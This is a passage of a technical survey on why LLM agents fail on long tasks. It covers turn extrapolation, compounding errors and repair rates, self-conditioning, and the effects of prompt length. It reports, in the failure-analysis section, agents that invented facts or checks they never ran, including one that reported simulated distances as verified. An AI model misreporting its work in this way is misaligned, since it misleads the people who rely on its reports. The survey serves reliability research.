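Nie and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-1.7B on 800 correct actions each, from either 200 workflows of 4 actions, 100 of 8, or 50 of 16. They then let each model run freely on 20 new tasks per length, allowing twice as many calls as the task required. Their training was purely supervised, whereas Kim and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, study horizon generalization with reinforcement learning.

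| Model and training | 4 actions | 8 actions | 16 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, no training on workflows | 2/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| 1.7B, trained on 4-action workflows | 20/20 | 5/20 | 0/20 |
| 1.7B, trained at the tested length | 20/20 | 20/20 | 17/20 |
| 8B, trained at the tested length | 20/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| 27B, trained at the tested length | 20/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 |

The 1.7B model could clearly learn 16-action workflows. Training on 4-action ones, even to a perfect score, did not teach it how.

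Nie and colleagues also tested each decision separately, restoring the correct state before every choice. Accuracy still fell, so errors that build on one another are not the main reason for the decline. On 16-action tasks, the short-trained model chose correctly in 50.4% of cases after the fourth operation, about what guessing between two candidates would give. On another set of 20 tasks, it got 79 of 80 choices right in operations 1 to 4, then 60 in operations 5 to 8, 49 in 9 to 12 and 42 in 13 to 16. Its accuracy began to fall just where its training had ended, on states that an expert would also have passed through.

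A rejected call does no harm here, so an agent that got the first four operations right and then guessed at every attempt would finish within the 32 allowed calls about 83% of the time. The short-trained model finished none of its free runs, which suggests that it also failed because it often stuck to a wrong choice after a rejection.

This test covered only one model trained on short tasks. Nie and colleagues trained a separate 27B model for each task length and did not run the 4-action model on longer tasks. A larger model may not fail in the same way, since the 27B model completed 16 of 20 tasks at the longest length without any training on workflows.

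### What the agent sees at each turn

The prompts in these tests used the full view, which shows the contents of every table made so far, about sixteen of them by the end of a 16-action task. Nie and colleagues also built a compact view, which shows only the tables needed for the correct next operation. If $A_t(k)$ is the content of table $k$ at turn $t$, and $I^*_t$ is the set of tables that the correct operation uses, then

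$$A^{\text{compact}}_t(k) = \begin{cases} A_t(k) & \text{if } k \in I^*_t,\\ \text{“available”} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The names of all tables remain in the prompt, and the candidates, tools and checks stay the same. With this change alone, the model trained on 4-action workflows went from 5/20 to 20/20 on 8-action tasks and from 0/20 to 18/20 on 16-action tasks. Its accuracy from correct states after the fourth operation rose from 50.4% to 98.3%. On a second set of 20 long tasks, it also went from 0/20 to 18/20.

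The compact view could help for two reasons. It makes a late prompt look much more like the prompts from training on short tasks, because it shows one table instead of sixteen. It also reveals part of the answer. Suppose the next operation sorts table a1 and the wrong candidate uses an older table, s0. The compact view shows the contents of a1 and hides those of s0, so the agent can find the right candidate by checking which table is visible. Building this view in a real task would require knowing the right next action, so Nie and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic aid and not as a way for an agent to manage its own memory.

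Several controls help to separate these reasons:

- **Relevance cue.** Adding the names of the needed tables to the full view raised success on 16-action tasks from 0/20 to 7/20. With the same cue, the compact view gave 19/20. Telling the model which table matters therefore helps but doesn't close the gap, although the model had not learned to use such a cue in training.
- **Recency mask.** This view shows the two newest tables, without consulting the correct answer. On one set of tasks the short-trained model still scored 0/20. On another it chose correctly from 294 of 320 correct states, up from 230 in the full view, but completed only 4 of 20 tasks.
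- **Irrelevant tables.** Adding eight tables of 32 rows to 8-action tasks lengthened the average prompt from 542 to 2,390 tokens. Correct choices went from 138 to 136 out of 160, and completed tasks from 8 to 7 out of 20. Some smaller additions did more harm, with no clear pattern.
- **Padding.** Meaningless text inside an existing table left accuracy on 4-action tasks at 100% up to about 800 tokens. At about 1,200 tokens it was 96.25%, a drop small enough to be chance.

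Prompt length is thus a poor explanation for the failure at 16 actions, where the average full-view prompt had only 752 tokens. No operation in the task used the extra tables in the third control as inputs, whereas the tables that accumulate in a real workflow have been used that way. These previously used tables may confuse the model, but the controls do not separate their effect from that of the relevant table's position or prominence.

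Keeping prompt length nearly constant was not enough to maintain success on longer tasks. With the recency mask, the average prompt grew only from 396 tokens on 4-action tasks to 430 on 16-action tasks, but success fell from 19/20 to 4/20. Errors compounding over more actions could account for much of that drop. An agent that chooses correctly 92% of the time (294 of 320 choices) would get 16 choices in a row right about 26% of the time.

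### Training in one view and testing in another

The compact view helped a model trained in the full view. Nie and colleagues then asked whether skills learned in the compact view carry over to the full view. They trained pairs of models, one in each view, on the same 800 actions from 16-action workflows, and tested both on 50 new 16-action workflows. For the 1.7B model, they repeated the training with three random seeds.

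| Training view → test view | 1.7B, three seeds | 8B, one seed |
|---|---|---|
| Full → full | 45, 49 and 35 of 50 | 50/50 |
| Full → compact | 24, 50 and 46 of 50 | 50/50 |
| Compact → full | 0, 0 and 0 of 50 | 0/50 |
| Compact → compact | 50, 50 and 50 of 50 | 49/50 |

Training and test tasks were equally long here, so length cannot explain the zeros. In the full view, the compact-trained 8B model chose correctly from only 336 of 800 correct states (42%). That is worse than guessing, which suggests a systematic error more than random ones. The model may have learned to pick whichever candidate's table was visible, a rule that doesn't help in the full view, where every table is visible.

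Such a shortcut can't fully explain the results. In a separate set of tasks, both candidates use the same visible table, and both can be carried out. The agent should remove rows with negative values if there are any, and otherwise sort the table, so changing one cell from +1 to −1 changes the right answer. Compact-trained models got both versions right for all 50 pairs in the compact view but for only 9 pairs in the full view. Models trained in the full view did no better than chance even when tested in that view, so training in the full view is not a general remedy.

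Training with the recency mask led to a similar failure. Three models trained this way completed 38, 44 and 43 of 50 workflows in the masked view they were trained on. Each completed all 50 in the compact view but only 2 in the full view. In a small pilot, a model trained on half full and half compact prompts completed 10 of 10 tasks in the compact view and 1 of 10 in the full view. A model trained on a mixture that included randomly hidden tables completed 6 of 10 in the full view, compared with 8 of 10 for a model trained only on full prompts. Ten tasks are too few to recommend either mixture.

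The crossover matters for turn extrapolation because long runs often change the form of the prompt as well as the number of turns. If the software starts to summarize or hide old results at a limit that training episodes never reached, the policy encounters a new prompt form and a new length at the same time. A drop in success at that point could come from the new prompt form alone.

These findings come from an unusually forgiving and narrow setting. Even in the full view, the evaluator narrows each decision to two options, one of them correct. Wrong calls in the main workflows leave the tables intact, and no task requires more than 16 actions. The experiments do not show how well a policy copes when it must find its own options, reconstruct the state from memory or repair damage.

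### Better decisions but fewer finished tasks

Nie and colleagues found a different pattern in ScienceWorld, a text simulator in which an agent carries out school science experiments. They fine-tuned a 27B model on recordings from five kinds of task, such as boiling, freezing and growing plants. Training on the compact view raised agreement with the recorded actions from about 35% to 78.6% in the compact view and 76.9% in the full view. In free runs on separate tasks, the models trained on the compact view completed 8 of 30 attempts in the full view and 6 of 30 in the compact view. The collapse seen in the table workflows therefore does not always occur, though the two views are also constructed differently in ScienceWorld.

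Another ScienceWorld experiment compared training on only short tasks with training on a mixture of lengths. Short tasks had a reference solution of at most 24 actions, medium tasks 25 to 40, and long tasks 41 to 100. Each row covers ten tasks, which models from three training seeds attempted with up to 100 calls.

| Training | Test tasks | Agreement with reference actions | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
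| Short only | Short | 87.0% | 26/30 |
| Short only | Medium | 65.4% | 15/30 |
| Short only | Long | 65.6% | 5/30 |
| Mixed lengths | Short | 81.9% | 13/30 |
| Mixed lengths | Medium | 83.0% | 9/30 |
| Mixed lengths | Long | 80.7% | 5/30 |

Overall, mixed-length training raised agreement from 69.8% to 81.6% but reduced the number of completed runs from 46 to 27 out of 90. On long tasks, agreement rose by 15 percentage points, but the number of completed runs did not increase.

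Imitation theory offers one explanation. Nie and colleagues measured agreement on states from the reference solution, and a model can do well on those while doing badly on the states it reaches by itself. In free runs, the simulator failed to recognise about 10% of the mixed-trained models' commands, compared with 4% for the short-trained ones. Agreement is also a crude measure, because many tasks have more than one good solution. The models completed 73 of the 180 runs, but they matched the reference action at every state in only 5 cases.

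The comparison does not show that long training examples are harmful, because the two groups of models learned from different recordings and Nie and colleagues chose the final versions by different procedures. The short and long test tasks also contained a different mix of the five experiments, so the fall from 26 to 5 completions among the models trained on short examples reflects the kind of task as well as its length.

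## How errors accumulate over many turns

An agent can fail a long task even if the late turns are no harder or less familiar than the early ones, because each extra turn is another chance to make a mistake. How fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and whether it can correct them. The simplest calculation assumes that it can't correct them and that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely.

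### Compounding without repair

An agent that gets each turn right with probability $p$ and never repairs a mistake succeeds over $n$ turns with probability $p^n$. At 256 turns, an agent with 99% accuracy per turn succeeds about 7.6% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy succeeds about 77% of the time. To succeed half the time, an agent needs $p = 0.5^{1/256} \approx 0.9973$, or one error in about 370 turns.

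| Accuracy per turn | 16 turns | 64 turns | 256 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 85% | 53% | 7.6% |
| 99.73% | 96% | 84% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 94% | 77% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 97% |

These differences are hard to detect in short tests. The agents in the last two rows are 20 percentage points apart at 256 turns but less than two points apart at 16, so a 16-turn test would need several hundred runs of each agent to tell them apart reliably.

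When the per-step accuracy $p$ is close to 1, the 50% horizon length is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task that the agent completes half the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al.) points out that a gain from 99% to 99.5% looks small on a test of single steps but is large on a long task.

### Adding repair

The formula treats every error as fatal. A slightly richer model has two states, correct and wrong. On each turn, a correct state becomes wrong with probability $e$, and a wrong state becomes correct again with probability $r$. If $c_t$ is the share of runs in a correct state after $t$ turns, then

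$$c_{t+1} = (1-e)\,c_t + r\,(1-c_t).$$

The share settles where the runs going wrong balance the runs recovering, $e\,c = r\,(1-c)$, which gives a long-run value of $c^* = r/(r+e)$. For runs that start out correct,

$$c_t = c^* + (1-c^*)(1-e-r)^t.$$

With $r = 0$ this reduces to $(1-e)^t$, the compounding formula. The table uses an error rate of 1% per turn throughout.

| Repair rate per turn | 16 turns | 64 turns | 256 turns | Long run |
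|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 53% | 7.6% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 54% | 14% | 9% |
| 1% | 86% | 64% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

An agent that takes an average of ten turns or fewer to repair an error does about as well at 256 turns as at 64. Its success depends on the ratio of $r$ to $e$ and hardly at all on task length.

To repair an error, the agent has to notice it and have some way to undo it. A coding agent often has both, because a failing test points to the problem and the file is still there to edit. In ListWorld, the list game described earlier, the agent cannot put back an element it has removed, so $r$ is zero. Real tasks usually contain both kinds of error. If 0.1% of turns do permanent damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file, success at 256 turns cannot exceed 77%, however well the agent repairs everything else. (The imitation-learning bounds depend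 on the same distinction, through the cost $u$ of a single wrong action.)

### The running-sum experiment

Both models use a constant error rate throughout a run. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that removes planning and knowledge as causes of failure. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the LLM receives one word, looks up its value and replies with the new running total. If the total is 57 and the next word is worth −64, the right answer is −7.

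In one experiment, Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion worked without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, fewer than half of the runs were still free of errors by turn 15. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but the model's accuracy fell as the run went on.

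Models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

Accuracy could fall because the history gets longer or because it fills up with mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share $q$ of them were wrong, and then measured accuracy at turn 100. If $a_1$ is accuracy at turn 1 and $a_{100}(q)$ is accuracy at turn 100 after such a history, the total decline splits into

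$$a_1 - a_{100}(q) = \underbrace{a_1 - a_{100}(0)}_{\text{longer history}} + \underbrace{a_{100}(0) - a_{100}(q)}_{\text{errors in the history}}.$$

Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at turn 1 even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. This further drop is called self-conditioning. Inherited errors alone don't explain it, because turn accuracy doesn't count errors carried over from earlier turns.

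Larger models handled length better, but not errors. Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict text, and the most likely continuation of a transcript full of mistakes is another mistake.

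Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which reason at length before each answer, did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Another is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh at each turn. Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not prevent self-conditioning.

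The thinking models did not refer to their earlier answers in their reasoning. Ignoring those answers works in this task because the history still contains every word the model has received, so the model can recompute the total from scratch. An agent that has edited files based on a wrong belief would have to correct those files as well as ignore what it wrote.

Sinha and colleagues also tried fixes for models without thinking. Showing only the most recent turns helped considerably, but this task requires only the latest total from earlier turns. Majority voting over several answers helped only a little. Asking models to recheck the previous total had mixed results. Gemma3 did better at first but ran out of context sooner. The researchers also tried rechecking with the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

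The paper's best-known scores measure how many additions a model can do in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy, not how well it performs over many turns. Of the 2025 models tested, GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

Evidence for self-conditioning in ordinary agent work is much weaker. Sinha and colleagues read published annotations of failed runs and judged that something similar had occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based household game. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, but an agent may also repeat mistakes because the task is too hard for it.

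### Later tests of carrying information forward

The best models of late 2026 still do worse as tasks gain more stages. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for simulated 3D worlds. At 13 stages, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code fell to about a fifth of their short-task level. GPT-6 Astra's score fell less in Codex CLI. The benchmark does not vary the errors in a model's history, so it cannot show whether these models self-condition.

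In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) ran a closer follow-up on Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off. At each of 400 steps, the model received a record containing a code and two numbers. It had to keep count of the records, copy the code in capitals, add the numbers and say whether the code had appeared before. Serval scored these four tasks separately over 20 runs.

A single error rate for the whole task would have hidden differences between its parts. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps, and errors in copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step. But the risk of a first error in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards.

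Despite the late rise in errors, the model got no worse at recognising codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps. It missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The late errors were mostly codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier that it failed to recognise, and new codes that it wrongly reported as repeats. It made one such false report before step 200 and 39 after it. Self-conditioning probably doesn't fully explain the rise, because the rise also appeared when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, although that left just five late errors.

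Serval also added 10 to the model's own answer at around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number, so the repair rate was close to zero. When the software stated the true count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps, which brought the repair rate close to one. Turn accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because each wrong count was exactly one more than the last.

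A single reminder was less reliable than repeated ones. In another experiment, irrelevant text before each message disrupted the count, and the software stated the true count once, just after the first error. Of the 15 runs with an error, 4 stayed correct after that until the end, 4 recovered for a while and then relapsed, 5 never recovered, 1 recovered only briefly, and 1 ended too soon to judge.

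A thinking model can carry exact information much further. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b compute an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to pass four large numbers correctly from call to call. On one provider, 34 sessions produced a hash and 21 of those hashes were correct, which implies 99.75% accuracy per call under the compounding formula. Another 71 sessions produced no hash. Counting them all as failures lowers the success rate to 20% and the implied accuracy to 99.2%, though some were development runs that Pai and Xian cut short.

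The failures clustered, whereas independent errors would have been spread evenly. Nearly half of the 71 sessions stopped within the first 24 calls. Seven long runs made the same mistake of jumping from round 39 of the calculation to round 48.

Success collapsed when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from the prompt, and moving the same text into the visible messages did not help. This seems to conflict with the running-sum result, in which thinking models did well without their earlier reasoning. Training may explain the difference, since Qwen3 learned to think without its earlier reasoning, while gpt-oss may have learned to rely on it.

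### Constant, rising or falling error rates

A success rate that fits the compounding formula $p^n$ does not prove that the error rate per step is constant. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine older models on four synthetic tasks, for a total of 10,664 runs. The formula fit best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, but accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Some of this decline may come from steps that were wrong only because an earlier step was wrong.

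Results on one of Mittal's tasks clearly depart from the formula. In this task, the agent follows a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with 8 links. At a steady error rate, it would have succeeded in 76% (87% squared) of runs with 16 links, but it succeeded in 13%. Judging from the published rates, there were only about 15 runs per condition, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance.

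A large decline can also fit a constant error rate. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), models carried out written arithmetic procedures, and the share of steps they completed before their first error fell from 88.8% in 5-step procedures to 28.4% in 95-step ones. A constant error rate of 3.9% per step would give a similar decline, from 89% to 25%. However, mistakes in tracking the state, such as using the wrong number or skipping a step, rose from 22.5% to 36.3% of first errors as procedures got longer.

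*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes a simple formula for a rising error rate, in which the risk at step $d$ is $\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma d/L$. Here $\epsilon_0$ is the starting risk, $\gamma$ sets how fast it rises, and $L$ is the number of steps over which the model can still use its own earlier results well. For small risks, success over $n$ steps is then roughly

$$\exp\!\left(-\epsilon_0 n - \frac{\gamma n^2}{2L}\right).$$

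Going from 16 to 256 steps multiplies the first term by 16 and the second by 256, so an increase too small to notice in short tests could dominate a long run. The paper found only a modest acceleration over the 60 steps it measured. It also found that an error at one step made an error at the next more likely.

METR's time-horizon data have led to the opposite claim, that the risk of failure falls during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that this risk is constant for each minute the task would take a human. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found it to be only a quarter to a sixth as long.

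Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) withdrew the suggestion after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, $S(t) = \exp[-(t/s)^k]$, where $s$ sets the time scale. The risk of failure is constant during the task if $k = 1$, rises if $k > 1$ and falls if $k < 1$. Hamilton estimated $k$ at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the mixture problem described earlier can hide even a rising risk. Zhao reanalysed the data using repeated runs of the same tasks. The estimates pointed to a rising risk for all five frontier models in METR's older dataset. In the newer dataset, five models allowed the most careful comparison, and the estimates pointed to a rising risk for three of them. But on tasks that people had timed, none of the newer dataset's ten frontier models showed a clear rise. The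 method also assumes that long tasks start out no harder than short ones, which Zhao's arithmetic experiments contradicted.

Those experiments allow a more direct test that applies the earlier doubling comparison within a single chain. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B's success over all 48 steps was 49.5 percentage points lower than expected from its first 24 steps if the risk of error had stayed constant. For gpt-oss-20b on 96-step chains, the gap was 13.2 points. Each comparison is within the same problem, so a mixture of easy and hard problems cannot explain the gap. On at least some problems, errors came faster in the second half. The result may not carry over to agents, which see the outcome of each action.

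### Errors and repairs in real runs

Agents working in real environments repair many of their errors. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs by seven models from 2025. Of the 610 successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error, so the compounding formula would have counted most of these successes as failures.

Human annotators checked an LLM's draft and marked the error that decided the outcome of each of the 1,184 failed runs. The median decisive error came at step 7, while the median failed run lasted 27 steps. A constant risk of about 9% per step would also put the median at step 7, so this result doesn't show that the risk falls later in a run. After the decisive error, the agent typically had only one step before the point from which it never recovered.

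The first visible sign of trouble usually came even later, around step 16. In one run, a command to enter the project folder failed silently at step 2. The agent then built a whole website in the wrong folder and got no error message until step 23.

Agents received error signals in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. They responded to at least one signal in time in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. An error seems to become harder to fix as the agent builds on it, so assuming a constant repair rate is too simple.

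In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues also classified the original fault in each of their 95 failed multi-agent runs, most of them from two question-answering systems. In 42% of runs, the fault was a bad decision made with adequate information. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or a check it had never carried out. Another 11% began when an agent misread or overlooked a result. In 71 of the 95 runs, the fault first corrupted the agents' plans or beliefs rather than a tool, a file or a message.

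In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of these runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent noted that the distances it was checking were "simulated" but still reported the result as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it. The study included only failed runs, so it missed errors that agents fixed in time and cannot be used to estimate how often repair works.

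Wang and colleagues also judged which safeguards could have detected each fault and reached the part of the system it affected. The table shows the main ones.

| Safeguard | Could have caught the fault | Most direct safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% | 11 runs |
| Goal and limits fixed at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 runs |
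| Rules for stalled runs and for stopping | 40% | 14 runs |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Tests | 21% | 8 runs |
| Saved checkpoints | 1% | 0 runs |

Checkpoints score so low because they don't detect errors. In 35 runs, restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough if something else had caught it. In 56 others, the error came from the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it after being restored.

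These figures are judgments about what might have helped, since Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with the safeguards in place. No human checked a sample of the LLM's annotations. In 59% of the runs where human annotators had labeled a decisive error, the LLM placed the original fault within one step of that error. Most of the runs were far shorter than 256 turns, with a median of 33 steps in one system and 9 in the other.

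Some failures came from outside the agents. A text search of the larger collection behind the study showed that a model provider's content filter had stopped 26 of 58 runs of one system. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written, and the collection's human annotators blamed an agent for it.

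## What a growing history does to decisions

An agent that keeps its full history reads a longer prompt at every turn, and the prompt fills up with old results, abandoned plans and mistakes. Either the added length or this content could make later decisions worse. Cutting almost any old text should help if the problem is length, but the choice of what to cut matters a lot if the problem is content.

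In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use "trajectory-induced degradation" for any harm that earlier work does to later work. They reserve the popular term "context rot" for harm caused by the growing text in the prompt, rather than by, say, files the agent has damaged.

### How fast the prompt grows

If each turn adds 500 tokens, 256 turns produce 128,000 tokens of history. At 4,000 tokens per turn, they produce about a million. The agent also rereads the history at every turn, so the total number of tokens it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. At 500 tokens per turn, it reads about 16 million tokens over 256 turns.

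Real coding sessions fall between these two rates. *TraceLab* covers 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers, who used the agents for their own research between September 2025 and June 2026. It measures sessions in steps, where a step is one model call plus any tool calls it makes.

| Tokens per step | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth of the prompt, when it grew | 1,719 | 1,838 |
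| New input, median | 857 | 886 |
| Output, median | 252 | 184 |
| Earlier text reread, median | 126,180 | 115,584 |
| Earlier text reread, 99th percentile | 918,111 | 231,040 |

At the average rates, 256 steps would add 440,000 to 470,000 tokens. Codex, which has the smaller context window, would have to compact its history well before that. Codex compacted its history in 18.4% of sessions, and Claude Code did so in 4.5%.

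Most sessions are much shorter than 256 steps, with a median of 15 steps that followed a tool result and a 90th percentile of 135. But the long sessions contain most of the steps, so the median step in either product followed well over 100,000 tokens of earlier text. Rereading that text made up 59.5% of the estimated cost, even though providers charge only about a tenth of the normal price for text they have stored from the previous step.

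### Why a long prompt can weaken a model

One possible reason is that attention gets spread too thinly. When a model produces a token, each of its attention heads gives every earlier token a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into weights:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose one relevant token scores 7 points higher than $n$ equally scored irrelevant ones. Its attention weight is $e^7/(e^7+n)$, or 52% with 1,000 irrelevant tokens and 1.1% with 100,000. Real models have many attention heads and can learn to separate scores more sharply, so the loss is usually far smaller. Text that resembles the relevant passage is harder to distinguish from it, and an agent's history is full of such text, for example three old versions of the file the agent is editing.

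Position in the context could also matter. A model receives each token's position, but few training texts require it to connect a decision with something 150,000 tokens earlier, so it gets little practice at this. In an agent's prompt, the instructions usually come first and the latest tool outputs last, so the distance between the instructions and the next action grows with every turn.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested whether distraction fully explains why models do worse on long inputs. Five models worked on maths, coding and question answering with inputs of different lengths. Even when a model could retrieve all the relevant information, its performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, at lengths well within the advertised limits. Replacing the irrelevant text with whitespace did not prevent the drop, and neither did masking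 it so that the model could attend only to the relevant tokens, or placing all the evidence directly before the question.

Masked distractors can't draw the model's attention, so the masking result suggests an effect of position. However, the tests used questions with a single answer, not tasks in which the model acts and sees the result.

### Long prompts in agent tasks

*When Refusals Fail* (2025) added padding to the prompts of agents that use tools. Performance dropped severely between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of padding, even with a declared context window of 2 million tokens. The drop appeared on harmless tasks as well as harmful ones, so refusals do not explain it. The effect also depended on whether the padding came before or after the task.

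*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) enlarges the environment instead of adding padding. In one of its 15 kinds of task, the agent collects final exam dates from a course website and emails, then enters them in a spreadsheet. The researchers can add courses, messages and irrelevant announcements without changing the instructions. They measured each environment's size by the number of tokens an agent must read to see everything it needs, and ran 75 tasks at each size.

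| Success at each environment size | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

These models date from late 2025, and their successors may decline less. The table also overstates the effect of length, because a larger environment can contain more exams to find and enter. At 256K, the environment no longer fits in the context windows of Claude Opus 4.5 (200,000 tokens) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (130,000). When a prompt exceeded the limit, the software dropped the oldest text.

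The failures in large environments look more like lapses than a lack of ability. One agent fetched the first 100 products in a shop that had more than 200, found no match and stopped. Another ignored an instruction to keep a file's column names. A third correctly read a machine's vibration value as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. Beyond 96K, most models stopped making more tool calls even though there was more to read.

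Zeng and colleagues also reduced the text in the prompt, while keeping the environment at 128K, by letting the model write a short program that calls the tools and returns only the final result. This raised GPT-5.2's success from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek's from 10.7% to 24.0%, and it shortened both models' runs. Less text in the prompt may well have helped, but a program that loops over every page of results also avoids the mistake of stopping after the first.

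### Many short turns or a few dense ones

A history of 128,000 tokens can consist of hundreds of short turns or a few very long ones. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang et al., 2026) compared the two using a game in which a simulated player tries to identify a hidden Pokémon. In each round, the player queries a search tool, guesses, and learns which attributes of its guess were right.

In the concise format, the tool returns only the candidates that meet every condition in the query. In the verbose format, it returns a full list for each condition, and the player has to find the overlap. Concise histories therefore need many more rounds to reach the same length. The tested models read a finished transcript and answered a question about it instead of playing the game themselves, so the results show how well models use a history, not how well they act as agents.

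The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy with histories of 128,000 tokens. "Evidence span" is the number of tokens a model has to go through to find and combine the information needed to answer one question.

| Format | Question is about | Evidence span | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | Feedback on guesses | 536 | 68.2% |
| Concise | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Concise | Tool outputs | 3,041 | 36.0% |
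| Verbose | Tool outputs | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Spreading a history over more turns lowered accuracy on questions about feedback and raised it on questions about tool outputs. In all four cases, accuracy was lower where the evidence span was longer. This pattern rests on four averages from one model, and the questions also differ in other ways. For example, some are about how often a value appeared across all rounds, which takes more counting when there are more rounds.

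Fang and colleagues also replaced every name and attribute with an arbitrary code, without changing the game's logic. On questions that ask for the hidden target, GPT-4.1 scored roughly 30–40% in the shorter histories with real names. With codes, nearly every model scored close to zero. Familiar names had apparently let the models rely on what they already knew about Pokémon instead of working through the history.

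Length still mattered within each format. In the concise format with real names, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below 40 and GPT-4.1 below 30 at a million tokens, while Grok 4.1 stayed above 50 even at 2 million. The decline at a given length therefore depends partly on the model.

### Changing the history but not its length

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, studied repeated games in which each player can gain by betraying the others but everyone does better if all cooperate. Copies of the same model played each other for 500 rounds and could see up to 80 of the most recent rounds, or none at all. The researchers tested seven open models on four games, and a longer visible history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations.

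The size of the decline varied widely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, gpt-oss-20b cooperated 92.1% of the time when given 2 past rounds and 20.6% when given 80. Mistral-7B's rate in the Trust Game, also counted among the 18 declines, fell only from 37.8% to 34.8%. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed above 90% at every history length from 2 to 80 rounds.

To separate the effect of the history's length from that of its content, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds of the Trust Game visible but replaced the oldest 78 with invented records in which both players cooperated.

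| Cooperation in the Trust Game | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 84.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.7% | 3.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 6.9% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 45.0% | 2.2% | 87.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 45.4% |

All five models cooperated more with the invented history than with 80 real rounds, so a history of that length does not in itself prevent cooperation. Cooperation generally fell again as the researchers restored more real rounds. With 40 real rounds, Llama-4-Scout's cooperation rate was down to 11.6%.

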